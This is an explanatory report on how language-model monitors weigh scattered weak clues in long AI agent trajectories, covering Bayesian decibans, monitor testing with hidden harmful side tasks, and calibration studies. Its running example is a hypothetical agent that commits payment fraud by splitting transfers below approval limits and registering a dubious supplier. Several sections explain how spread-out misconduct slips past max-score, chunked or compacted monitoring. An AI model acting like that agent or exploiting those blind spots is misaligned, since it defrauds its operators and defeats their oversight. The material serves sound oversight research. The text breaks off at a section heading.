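# How Language Models Combine Many Weak Clues Across Long Agent Trajectories

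## Weak clues, long agent records and the monitors that read them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own by reading files, running programs and sending messages, checking each result before it picks the next step. AI developers, outside evaluators and governments now use a second language model to read the written record of these steps and judge whether the agent did something harmful. A single step can be enough to show harm, such as copying a customer database to a stranger's server, but sometimes the only evidence is a set of weak clues, any of which could also appear in the record of an agent that did nothing harmful.

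Suppose an agent handles a company's supplier payments for a month, taking 500 steps. It opens invoices, matches them to orders, looks up bank details, sends money and files a report. Ten of the steps are slightly odd. At step 14 it opens the list of approval limits, which the task does not require. At step 61 it registers a new supplier that has no website. It pays that supplier's first invoice, which is for a round sum, on the day it arrives, though other suppliers wait thirty days. Later the supplier's bank details change. At step 240 the agent pays a different firm in two halves, each just under the amount that needs a manager's signature. It closes a duplicate-payment warning without a comment, notes one approval as "by phone", and deletes a working spreadsheet. At step 488 it files the monthly report without the usual list of new suppliers.

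Each of these has an ordinary explanation. Many small firms have no website, and people do approve things by phone. A manager would ignore any one item but would probably start asking questions after seeing all ten on one page. The manager could still be wrong, because honest agents also leave oddities, especially over 500 steps. To judge the ten items, the manager needs to know whether an honest month would produce fewer.

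This is usually the job of a monitor, a language model that reads an agent's record and judges whether the agent did something harmful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes such monitors as common. Some read the agent's actions, some its written reasoning, and some both. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls them the main oversight of the agents that AI developers run internally. A monitor's verdict can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains, and the behaviour to catch includes plain mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. The verdict need not be final. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts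 with activation probes, small detectors that work on a model's internal signals, and then moves to a model-based reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people.

An agent can also come across weak clues like these when nobody has asked it to look for fraud. Suppose the dishonest bookkeeper is a human, the ten oddities are in ledgers and emails, and the company has asked an agent to reconcile the accounts. The agent finds the oddities one at a time as it works, and the evidence is as weak and scattered as it was for the monitor.

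### The record and its length

An agent's trajectory, or transcript, is the full record of its run. It contains the instructions, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. When the payments agent looks up a supplier's bank details, the trajectory includes both the query and the result from the database.

Engineers measure the length of a trajectory in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. English averages about 1.33 tokens per word. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses that rate to estimate that *War and Peace*, at some 566,000 words, is about 753,000 tokens long. If each step of the payments run takes up 1,000 tokens, a modest amount for a step that includes an invoice and a database reply, the trajectory has 500,000 tokens.

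A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process in one call. Tolstoy's novel fits in the 1.05-million-token window of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but is far too long for the 200,000-token window of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Even when a whole record fits in the window, the model's answer can depend on only a few of its tokens.

### The parts of the job

Adding up weak clues involves several tasks, and a reader can be good at some and bad at others.

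The reader first has to notice the clue, which is hard because most weak clues are odd only by comparison. A same-day payment looks normal until the reader knows that other suppliers wait thirty days, and that fact is elsewhere in the record.

The monitor then has to weigh the clue by how much more often a dishonest agent would do this than an honest one. Deleting a working spreadsheet should count for very little, since honest agents often do it when tidying up. Splitting a payment into amounts just below the signature limit should count for more. A monitor can notice a clue and still misjudge its weight. Monitors have described an out-of-place action quite accurately in their notes, then explained it away as part of the task and given the run a low score.

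The instructions operators write for a monitor partly determine how it weighs clues. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on an agent that makes bank transfers. Under the standard prompt, accessing information is never suspicious in itself, even when the information is sensitive or seems irrelevant. Suspicion begins when the agent shares the information outside or misuses it. A monitor that followed this rule would give no weight to the payments agent's look at the approval limits. The rule makes sense because agents constantly open irrelevant files, and a monitor that reacted to each one would be useless, but a little evidence is lost each time the monitor ignores an access.

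Collecting means finding all the clues, wherever they appear, and treating the one at step 14 the same as the one at step 488. It includes clues in the agent's favor. If the head of finance wrote at step 30, "please pay the new supplier at once, they are short of cash", the same-day payment is no longer odd. A reader who gathers only the suspicious items will miss that.

Some of the clues share a cause, so the reader has to give them less weight. The missing website, the round sum and the changed bank details all concern one supplier. If that supplier is a genuine one-person business that opened last month, all three would be expected, and counting them separately against the agent would overstate the evidence. Repetition can also lead the reader to overcount. The missing website may appear in a search result, the agent's reasoning and a note to the file, but these are three mentions of the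 same fact.

The last step is to combine the weights into an overall judgment and compare it with a threshold. Ten small weights can add up to a large one if the clues are independent. The right threshold depends on how rare fraud is among such runs and how much harm a false alarm does.

A mistake in any of these parts can produce the same wrong result. If a monitor wrongly clears the payments agent, it may have missed six clues, or found all ten but given each too little weight, or added them up correctly but compared the total with a threshold that was too high. The final result doesn't show which mistake occurred, so experiments that isolate one part are useful even when they involve no agents or sabotage.

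### Finding one thing and adding up many

Much of what researchers know about how language models handle long texts comes from needle tests. In the best-known version, Needle in a Haystack, the tester inserts a sentence at a chosen depth in a long body of unrelated essays and asks the model for the fact it contains. Belcak and colleagues ran 125 such cases, with texts of 16,000 to roughly 500,000 tokens. The model only has to find the inserted sentence and can ignore the rest of the text.

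An aggregation task has no such shortcut, because the answer depends on many parts of the text together. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of these tasks. Half of it consists of long lists of short texts, each with a date and a user number. The model has to label every text, for instance as positive or negative in sentiment, and then answer a question about the whole list, such as which label is most common or whether one label became more frequent after a certain date. To keep the labeling easy, the researchers removed every item that two modest models both got wrong, so that a low score would point to trouble with gathering and counting.

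Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could, in principle, do this half of the benchmark by asking a model about each item separately and tallying the answers. The other half is harder to do this way. Its questions are about how many dice rolls or spells occurred in transcripts of a group playing Dungeons & Dragons. Players talk about one spell over many turns, return to it an hour later, and sometimes later revise what happened. A reader who takes the lines one by one will miss some events and count others twice.

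Agent trajectories are closer to the game transcripts. Whether a transfer at step 300 is right can depend on an email at step 40, and the agent may mention the transfer five more times. The payments case also requires combining clues that have unequal weights, which nobody has written down. Neither half of Oolong requires this. In the game transcripts, for example, each spell counts as one.

Many tests of monitors are needle tests in this sense, because the harmful action sits in one place and is clearly harmful once seen. A good result on these tests shows that a monitor can find such an action in a long record, but it is much weaker evidence that the monitor can combine weak clues like the ten oddities.

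### How researchers test a monitor

The usual test uses two sets of trajectories. In one set, an agent does an ordinary task, such as paying invoices. In the other, testers give an agent the same sort of task along with a hidden harmful one, such as sending $5,000 to an outside account. The monitor receives the ordinary task, a description of what to look for and the trajectory, which in some tests leaves out the agent's reasoning. It never receives the hidden instruction. It then gives each trajectory a suspicion score for how likely it is that something is wrong. Agents sometimes refuse the hidden task or fail at it, so testers may exclude those runs when they calculate how much the monitor caught.

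Testers can also create guilty records by editing innocent ones. Yang and colleagues took innocent runs of an agent that reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. They lengthened the runs with harmless searches and planted violations at the beginning, middle or end. One of their four types of violation is close to the payments case. The record contains three transfers of $3,100, with ordinary messages in between, instead of a single forbidden transfer of $9,500, so the monitor has to add up the amounts. For this type, the innocent version of each guilty run is the same record without the planted transfers, so any difference in score must come from them. The drawback is that no agent produced the guilty record from start to finish.

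Neither method guarantees that the harmful runs resemble real misbehaviour, and the choice of method matters. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of harmful runs, depending on how the testers had generated them.

A monitor flags a run when the run's score is above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of innocent runs it flags, so a monitor that flags 50 of 1,000 innocent runs has a false positive rate of 5%. Testers often fix this rate first, set the threshold to match, and then report the share of guilty runs the monitor caught. Otherwise, a monitor could appear to perform well by flagging nearly everything.

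AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen guilty record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, with a tie counting as half. If two guilty runs score 4 and 2, and three innocent runs score 1, 2 and 3, there are six pairs. The guilty run scores higher in four of them and ties in one, so the AUROC is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75. Random scoring would average 0.5. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. Only the highest thresholds matter to a company that can review just one innocent run in a hundred, and two monitors with the same AUROC can differ a lot at those thresholds.

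AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a monitor halves all its numbers. The Brier score would change. For monitors that state a probability, it is the average squared difference between that probability and the truth, with 1 for guilty and 0 for innocent. A monitor that gives a guilty run 0.8 and an innocent run 0.3 is off by 0.2 and 0.3, so its Brier score is the average of 0.04 and 0.09, or 0.065. Lower is better, and a monitor that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. Both measures are useful for weak clues, because a monitor can rank runs sensibly while its probabilities are far too close to 0.5 or far too extreme.

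### Why length matters now

Coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, about two thirds the length of *War and Peace*. Most earlier tests of monitors stayed below 100,000, and the longest group of records in Yang and colleagues' bank-transfer tests begins at 50,000. Results from short records do not automatically apply to long ones, partly because monitors miss more as the transcript grows, and partly because an honest agent that takes five times as many steps will take roughly five times as many odd ones. Ten odd steps in 500 may deserve a closer look when ten in 5,000 do not, so a monitor that only counts odd steps will misjudge one of the two records.

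Long records are also expensive to process. On three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), Belcak and colleagues found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token context window as with a 16,000-token one. A monitor that reasons at length before it gives a score incurs this extra cost on every run. Agents can avoid much of it through compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a shorter version, and Belcak and colleagues found that models lose little or no task accuracy when they do this. But compaction carries a risk that task accuracy does not measure. When the agent that reconciles the accounts summarizes its history, the summary may well keep what the task needs but omit that a supplier's website was missing. When the supplier's bank details later change, the agent can no longer connect the change to the missing website.

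Operators could instead split the record into short pieces. But a monitor that reads the payments run in fifty-step pieces will find about one oddity in each, and no piece alone justifies an alarm.

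## The arithmetic of combining weak clues

British codebreakers in the Second World War used a calculation to choose between theories about a cipher based on many small hints. The same calculation determines whether the ten oddities in the payments case together justify an alarm.

### Odds and decibans

The calculation is easiest in odds. The odds of a theory are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. Take the theory that an agent did something harmful. The probability that the agent is guilty and leaves a certain clue equals the probability of guilt times the probability that a guilty agent leaves that clue. The same holds for innocence. Dividing the product for guilt by the product for innocence gives Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

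odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (probability of the clue if guilty ÷ probability of the clue if innocent)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A clue that guilty agents leave twice as often as innocent ones has a ratio of 2 and doubles the odds of guilt. If both leave a clue equally often, the ratio is 1 and the clue doesn't change the odds, however strange it looks.

With several clues, the reader multiplies by each ratio in turn, provided the clues are independent given the truth. This means that among guilty runs, the ones with a given clue are no more likely than the rest to have another, and likewise among innocent runs. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

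log-odds after the clues = log-odds before + sum of the weights of evidence

A clue's weight of evidence is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Turing measured it in decibans, or ten times the base-10 logarithm, in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper that Britain kept secret for decades. His example is a man who may have died of heart failure, using statistics he says are probably wrong. One man in five dies this way, so the odds start at 1 to 4, or -6 decibans. The man died in bed, as do 2/3 of heart-failure victims and 1/4 of other men, which adds 4.3. His father died of heart failure (2/5 against 1/6), which adds 3.8, and his bedroom was on the ground floor (1/2 against 1/20), which adds 10. The total is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 that he died of heart failure.

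The statistician I. J. Good was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941 and later developed weight of evidence into a general theory. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, credits Turing with the deciban, a unit for weight of evidence, and traces its name to Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' scoring sheets were printed. Good considers a deciban about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can detect. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26, three roughly double them, and ten multiply them by ten.

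### Ten odd steps and 490 quiet ones

Suppose one payments run in 1,000 is dishonest. The odds of fraud then start at 1 to 999, or -30 decibans. Suppose also that a dishonest agent is twice as likely as an honest one to produce each of the ten oddities. Each oddity adds 3 decibans, so all ten add 30 and bring the total to about zero. The manager should apparently think fraud is as likely as not.

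That answer leaves out the other 490 steps. If a dishonest agent produces odd steps more often, it must produce ordinary steps less often, so every ordinary step is slight evidence of honesty. Good's survey *Weight of Evidence* illustrates this with a die that may be loaded. A fair die shows a six one time in six, and a loaded die shows it one time in three. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, but every other number multiplies them by 4/5, a loss of about one deciban.

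For the payments agent, suppose 2% of steps are odd under wrongdoing and 1% otherwise. An odd step still has a likelihood ratio of 2. A quiet step has a ratio of 0.98/0.99, which subtracts only about 0.044 decibans, but 490 quiet steps together subtract 21.6. Counting them lowers the net evidence from +30 decibans to +8.5, and the probability of fraud from 50% to about 0.7%.

Counting runs gives the same result. Of 100,000 payments runs, 100 are dishonest, and about 13 of these will have exactly ten odd steps. About 1,784 of the 99,900 honest runs will also have exactly ten. So if the manager finds ten oddities on one page, the month was almost certainly honest and happened to have twice the usual five.

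At these rates, seven or fewer odd steps in a run are evidence of honesty. More than a fifth of dishonest runs have that few, so even a monitor that did the arithmetic perfectly would lower its estimate of the probability that those runs were dishonest. It takes about 17 odd steps to bring the odds to even, and only about one dishonest run in forty has that many. Turing found that this much variation is normal. If the total weight of evidence follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about three times the square root of its average, both in decibans, so an average of 16 comes with a standard deviation of about 12. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, calls this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics" because it shows how easily evidence can mislead.

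The quiet steps count for this much only if a dishonest agent is more likely than an honest one to do something odd at every step. But in 400 of the 500 steps the agent might only be looking up invoices, which honest and dishonest agents would do in the same way. Those steps have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they don't change the odds. If all ten oddities fall in the other 100 steps, the 90 quiet steps among them subtract only 4 decibans, and the probability of fraud rises to about 29%. However, the monitor has to decide which steps are relevant before it sees where the oddities are. If it chooses afterwards, it can make almost any run look fraudulent by counting only the steps around the oddities.

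### Clues that share a cause

Simple addition also fails when clues are related. Good's general rule still works. The weight of two clues together is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second *given the first*. A clue that the monitor has already counted, such as another mention of the missing website, therefore has a weight of zero. Good applies this to trials. A juror should not treat the fact that someone is on trial as evidence of guilt, because the evidence that led to the trial will be presented in court and the juror would be counting it twice. The same error can occur when a detector that uses little compute passes suspicious runs to a second monitor, if the second monitor counts both the referral and the oddities that caused it.

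Dependence can also make clues stronger in combination. A payment just below the signature limit is common, and so is a second payment to the same firm. Two such payments on one day, each for half of the same bill, are much more suspicious. A monitor that scores each payment separately and adds the scores will underestimate how suspicious they are together.

The usual worry, though, is overcounting, and for one simple case a formula shows how bad it gets. Let k clues each measure the same thing with an error, and let every pair of errors have the same correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If each error has a variance of 1, the average of the k clues has an error variance of (1 + (k - 1)r)/k. The average of n independent clues would have a variance of 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

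n = k / (1 + (k - 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources of this kind, with normally distributed errors, and found that the limits on their combined precision can be remarkably low. At r = 0.3, ten clues are worth 2.7 independent ones. A hundred are worth 3.3, and no number of further clues is worth more than that, because n can never exceed 1/r. If the payments agent's ten oddities were correlated to this degree, they would supply about 8 decibans instead of 30, even before the monitor considered the quiet steps. (It would be wrong to subtract the full 21.6 for those as well, since they are probably correlated too.)

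The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no clues, because their errors are not normally distributed. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for three agreeing reports that share a source, each right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, the three are equivalent to 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. At 0.6, they are equivalent to 1.27, while the formula gives 1.36. The formula's values are slightly too high, but much closer than counting all three reports in full. Experiments are needed to show whether language models make any such discount.

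### Adding the scores or taking the highest

Most monitors do not produce likelihood ratios. They may give each step a suspicion score, which leaves 500 scores to combine into one verdict. The obvious choices are to add the scores or take the highest. Some monitors take the highest when they read a record in pieces.

Suppose an honest agent's step scores are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of 500 such scores has a standard deviation of about 22.4, and the highest is typically about 3. If a dishonest agent scores 0.5 higher on 100 of the steps, the sum rises by 50, or 2.2 standard deviations. The highest score rises only from about 3.0 to about 3.2, because the small increase rarely lands on a step that was already extreme. If one blatant act instead raises a single step's score by 6, the sum rises by only 0.27 standard deviations, but the highest score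 roughly doubles.

The table shows the share of dishonest runs that each method would catch if it flagged 1% of honest ones. In the last column, the monitor uses both methods and allows each half the false alarms.

| Effect of the wrongdoing on the scores | Sum | Highest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps raised by 0.5 each | 46% | 2% | 37% |
| One step raised by 6 | 2% | 97% | 96% |

Each method is nearly useless in the case that suits the other. A monitor that takes the highest score will therefore do better on a needle test, which contains a single blatant action, even if it would miss almost every fraud spread across many actions. Using both methods has surprisingly little downside, at least in this idealized case.

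Taking the highest score can also agree with Bayes' theorem. If a dishonest agent does exactly one bad thing, at an unknown step, the likelihood ratio for the whole run is the average of the ratios for the 500 steps. A single very high score dominates that average. Adding the logarithms would be wrong here because it treats every step as a separate chance to see wrongdoing.

Experiments on real scores have had mixed results. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses scores from a verifier, a model that judges after each action whether an agent is on course for a correct answer. It learns from labeled runs how much more common a sequence of scores is among failures than among successes, which amounts to accumulating a likelihood ratio. On HotpotQA, a set of questions, it caught 78% of failed runs with a false-alarm limit of 40%. A rule that looked only for a single bad score,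 with a carefully set threshold, caught 36%. Part of that gap arises because the single-score rule raised alarms less often, with false alarms on only 12% of successful runs, compared with 31% for *E-valuator*.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) then found that a single threshold did about as well as the accumulating method on mathematics problems and raised the alarm sooner. On harmful text, each approach did better on one of two datasets. Neither study provides much evidence about scattered clues, because each score was generally based on everything up to that point. Even a rule that used only one late score could therefore draw on clues from earlier steps.

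### Deciding while the agent is still working

A monitor that follows an agent live has to decide after each step whether to raise an alarm, clear the run or keep reading. The standard rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Turing had arrived at the same kind of method independently. The monitor keeps a running total of the weights of evidence and stops when the total reaches an upper or a lower threshold. For a false alarm rate a and a miss rate b, the thresholds are approximately

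upper = 10 log₁₀((1 - b)/a)

lower = 10 log₁₀(b/(1 - a))

With 1% false alarms and 10% misses, the monitor raises an alarm at about +19.5 decibans and clears the run at about -10.

The payments run ends at +8.5 without reaching either threshold. This is expected because, at the assumed rates, each step by a dishonest agent adds only 0.017 decibans on average. The test would need nearly 1,000 steps to reach a decision on a typical dishonest run and about 700 on an honest one. Wald's test already needs the fewest steps on average among tests with the same error rates, so better clues or a longer record would help the monitor more than a different stopping rule.

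Even an alarm at +19.5 would usually be false, because the thresholds don't account for the base rate. If one run in 1,000 is dishonest, the odds that a flagged run is dishonest are about 1 to 11. Among 1,000 runs, the monitor would have a 90% chance of catching the dishonest one and would also flag about ten honest ones. That may be acceptable if an alarm means that a person spends five minutes reading, but not if it freezes the company's payments.

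Many monitors use a cruder rule. They check a score after every step and raise an alarm the first time it crosses a fixed threshold. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, an honest run of 500 steps has a 99.3% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the rate for the whole run at 1%, the chance of a false alarm on each check would have to be about 1 in 50,000.

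Medical statisticians met the same problem when they repeatedly tested a trial's results as patients came in. Each test reuses the data from earlier ones, so false alarms build up more slowly than with independent checks. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts McPherson's finding that ten tests raise a 5% false positive rate to nearly 20%. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), the rate reached 37.6% with 100 tests. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the rate can reach 100% if there is no limit on the data.

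A threshold on the accumulated likelihood ratio avoids this problem. An innocent run has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a ratio of 100, no matter how often the monitor looks. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) applies to Wald's test. (A ratio of 100 is 20 decibans. Wald's 19.5 is slightly lower because it is an approximation and allows for some misses.) The bound holds because the average likelihood ratio in favor of a false theory is exactly 1, which is another of Turing's discoveries. For a fair die, sixes contribute 1/6 × 2 and the other numbers 5/6 × 4/5, which add up to 1. If 2% of innocent runs reached a ratio of 100 and the monitor stopped there, those runs alone would bring the average to 2, which is impossible.

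Testers without trustworthy likelihood ratios can set the threshold using whole runs. They take a set of innocent runs, note the most suspicious score in each, and place the threshold so that only the permitted share of those scores exceeds it. Sadhuka and colleagues show that testers need at least 299 innocent runs to be 95% sure that the false positive rate is at most 1%. When the researchers skipped this step on HotpotQA and treated the verifier's raw scores as accurate, a threshold meant to allow a 40% false positive rate produced a rate of 60%.

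### What a real monitor doesn't know

The payments calculation used the likelihood ratio of each clue, the base rate and the dependence between clues. No real monitor has these numbers, and the answer is very sensitive to all of them.

Nobody has measured how often dishonest agents register suppliers without websites, so a monitor has to guess. If it overrates each of the ten clues by one deciban, a barely perceptible amount, the total is ten decibans too high and the odds are ten times too large. Random errors of that size would partly cancel, leaving a typical total error of about three decibans, but a monitor that is generally too lenient or too suspicious will make errors in the same direction, which do not cancel. Researchers can use simpler problems with known answers to test how close language models come to the right weights.

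Knowing the likelihood ratios of odd steps would not be enough either, because the weight of a quiet step depends on the underlying rates. Suppose odd steps make up 1% of a dishonest run and 0.5% of an honest one. Each odd step still has a likelihood ratio of 2, but a quiet step now subtracts only half as much from the log-odds of fraud. The same ten odd steps in 500 then give a probability of fraud of about 8% instead of 0.7%. To tell these cases apart, a monitor would need to know how many odd steps an ordinary run contains, which it cannot learn from a single record. An operator with an archive of past runs could easily supply the figure, at least for honest agents.

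The base rate is harder to estimate. If one run in 100 were dishonest, the original evidence of +8.5 decibans would give a probability of nearly 7%. But the base rate depends on whether the operator counts all runs by all agents, only payments runs, or only payments runs by this model since its last update. Good raises the same problem for criminal trials, where the starting odds against the accused depend on whether the court treats them as a random person in the world or as someone from the village where the crime took place. A new model may have no confirmed cases of dishonesty, and Turing simply guessed in such situations. He put the chance of a certain cipher rule at 1 in 5,000,000 and described part of his reasoning as "a complete guess".

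Dependence between clues is probably the hardest to estimate, because there are far more combinations of clues than individual clues. Sadhuka and colleagues' method learns from whole sequences of scores, so dependence doesn't have to be specified, and a few hundred labeled runs were enough. However, those runs ended in right or wrong answers, and wrong answers are common. Because confirmed sabotage is rare, a sabotage monitor would have to learn how clues are related mostly from staged runs, which may not resemble real ones.

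Turing also warned that the true theory may be one that nobody has put forward. The payments calculation allowed only for an honest agent and a dishonest one. Suppose that one run in 50 comes from a careless agent. It steals nothing, but 2% of its steps are odd, the same rate as for the dishonest agent. Odd steps therefore cannot distinguish carelessness from fraud. However many the monitor counts, carelessness remains 20 times as likely as fraud, and the probability of fraud can never exceed 1 in 21. To raise that probability further, the monitor needs clues that a careless agent would rarely leave, such as a bill split into two payments just below the signature limit.

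## How much weight models give a single clue

A monitor reading the payments agent's record has to guess how much weight to give each oddity. Researchers can measure the weight a language model gives a clue and, in problems with known answers, compare it with the correct weight.

### Reading a weight off two probabilities

To measure how much weight a model gives a clue, researchers ask it for a probability before and after it sees the clue, convert both to log-odds and subtract the first from the second. Suppose a monitor puts the probability of fraud at 20%, reads that the new supplier has no website, and then says 33%. The odds have doubled from 1:4 to about 1:2, so the monitor gave the missing website a weight of about 3 decibans. A monitor that went from 2% to 4% gave it about the same weight, though its probability rose by only two points. Because this measure adjusts for the starting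 probability, researchers can use it to compare a suspicious model with a trusting one.

Very small weights are hard to measure this way, because models that write their probabilities tend to use round numbers. One deciban raises a probability of 50% to 56%, but a probability of 1% only to 1.26%. A quiet step in the payments case had a weight of 0.044 decibans, and a model that answers in whole percentages cannot express a change that small. If an operator asked such a model for a new probability after each of the 500 steps, only the unusual steps would change its answer.

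### Biological hypotheses with known answers

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) applied the method to about 96,000 hypotheses from cancer biology and genetics. Each hypothesis predicts the result of one real experiment, which is hidden from the model. The model reads the hypothesis and up to 16 results from other experiments, then states the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis. The researchers show the model the same case 17 times, first with no evidence and then with one more result each time, to see how each result changes the stated probability.

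One hypothesis is that encorafenib, a melanoma drug, raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The hidden experiment supported this hypothesis. In the evidence, the drug lowered the gene's activity in a lung cancer line and raised it by about as much in a skin cancer line. A different drug had no effect on the gene in the stomach line, and three more results involve unrelated drugs and cells. Much of the evidence is this weak, and 88% of the results in the drug experiments are inconclusive on their own.

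The researchers chose the cases so that half the hypotheses are true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading models of mid-2026, ranked the hypotheses by likelihood fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. Given one true and one false hypothesis, each model would rate the true one higher about three times in four. But their Brier scores were 0.277 and 0.288, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

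The main problem was that the models' probabilities were too low, meaning that the hypotheses came true more often than the models predicted. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but the term here doesn't mean that the probabilities were too close to 50%.

The models may give low probabilities partly because they reasonably expect most such hypotheses to fail. Outside the benchmark, only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and only 9.7% of the tests of whether a cancer cell line needs a certain gene come out positive. A model with that expectation will do badly on a sample where half the hypotheses succeed. The results by subject fit this explanation. Opus 5 did worse on the drug hypotheses (Brier score 0.338) than on the genetic ones (0.202), which come from a catalog made up mostly of confirmed associations. This is probably not the full explanation, because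 telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities only modestly and made their rankings worse.

Rescaling helped much more. The researchers multiplied each model's log-odds by one constant and added another, fitting both to cases whose answers they knew. This brought Opus 5 down to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.206, and barely changed the rankings. So the models had extracted useful information from the evidence but reported it on the wrong scale. A company could correct its monitor the same way, but only if it had many confirmed cases of wrongdoing to fit the constants to.

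### Steps that are too large

A model's final probability can be too low even if the model overreacts to each clue. Igoe and colleagues tested the size of single updates against how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. Suppose a new clue moves a model from 20% to 50%, an increase of 6 decibans. If the update is the right size, the odds that such hypotheses are true should be 6 decibans higher than for hypotheses where the model was also at 20% but the new clue hardly moved it. If the odds are only 3 decibans higher, the update was twice as large as it should have been. The researchers sorted each model's updates into five groups by size and direction, made this comparison for each group, and fitted a line through the results. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means the model overreacts.

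Every model had a slope below 1, which means it overreacted to the clue. The lowest slope was 0.13, for the small open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B when it answered without reasoning first. Its updates were about eight times too large. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less.

Part of this apparent overreaction is an artifact of the measurement. The written answers are randomly sampled, so two consecutive probabilities can differ by chance, which looks like overreaction. The slope also excludes every case where the stated probability did not change, which was 68% of cases for one model. The test therefore misses underreaction when a model leaves its probability unchanged after a weak clue.

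Suppose a hypothesis has an even chance of being true and a new result is worth +3 decibans, so the right answer is 67%. A model that makes both errors, starting at 20% and doubling the result's weight, goes up by 6 decibans and reaches 50%, which is still too low. If the result were worth -3 decibans, the right answer would be 33%, and the same model would end at 6%.

Large steps in opposite directions also partly cancel out. After all 16 pieces of evidence, Opus 5 had moved an average of only 1.4 decibans toward the truth.

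The researchers then checked whether the weight a model gives two results together equals the sum of the weights it gives them separately. They took a result that clearly supported the hypothesis, made a mirror image that counted equally against it, and showed the model each one alone and then both together. GPT-5.6 Sol was off by only 0.26 decibans and Opus 5 by 1.55, while Qwen3 without reasoning was off by 7.54. This is encouraging for the leading models, though a model that ignored both results would also pass.

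In a last test, the researchers put one compelling result at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten and filled the other places with neutral results in a fixed order. Position made no measurable difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 gave the result 0.27 decibans less weight when it came first, an effect too small to matter much. Qwen3 without reasoning gave it 0.69 decibans more weight when it came first. Position may matter more in a transcript of 500,000 tokens, which is very different from a list of ten short items.

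### Training a model to weigh evidence

A model can learn better weights if its training rewards accurate probabilities. This requires a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best average score only by stating the true probability. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

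Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3 with such rules. One gives a probability immediately, one reasons first, and one is a classifier that outputs a number instead of writing it as text. The table compares them with the untrained models. The pair error is how far a model departs from simple addition in the mirror-image test, and the last column is the extra weight a result got for coming first.

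| Model | Brier score | AUROC | Pair error (decibans) | Extra weight when first (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 1.55 | -0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.26 | -0.03 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 | 7.54 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 | 2.87 | +0.20 |
| Trained, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.94 | +0.18 |
| Trained, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.98 | -0.27 |
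| Trained classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 4.16 | +1.01 |

Training raised the slope of the version without reasoning from 0.13 to 0.89, so its updates were nearly the right size. The classifier made the best forecasts, but its slope was only 0.41, so its updates were still more than twice too large. Chance cannot explain this, because its answers involve no random sampling. The classifier also did worst of the seven on position. A monitor could therefore score well on complete records while giving single clues quite wrong weights.

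The researchers also trained the classifier on two of the three subjects and tested it on the third. It kept between 26% and 70% of the improvement in Brier score from training on all three. Nearly all of the retained improvement was in calibration, meaning that the classifier's probabilities were at about the right level. It kept essentially none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Even the calibration may not be a general skill, since the researchers acknowledge that it may have carried over because half of the hypotheses in every subject were true. A monitor trained on payments fraud might therefore be poor at identifying which oddities matter in a software project, and its probabilities might also reflect the wrong base rate.

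### Clues that fade and clues that stick

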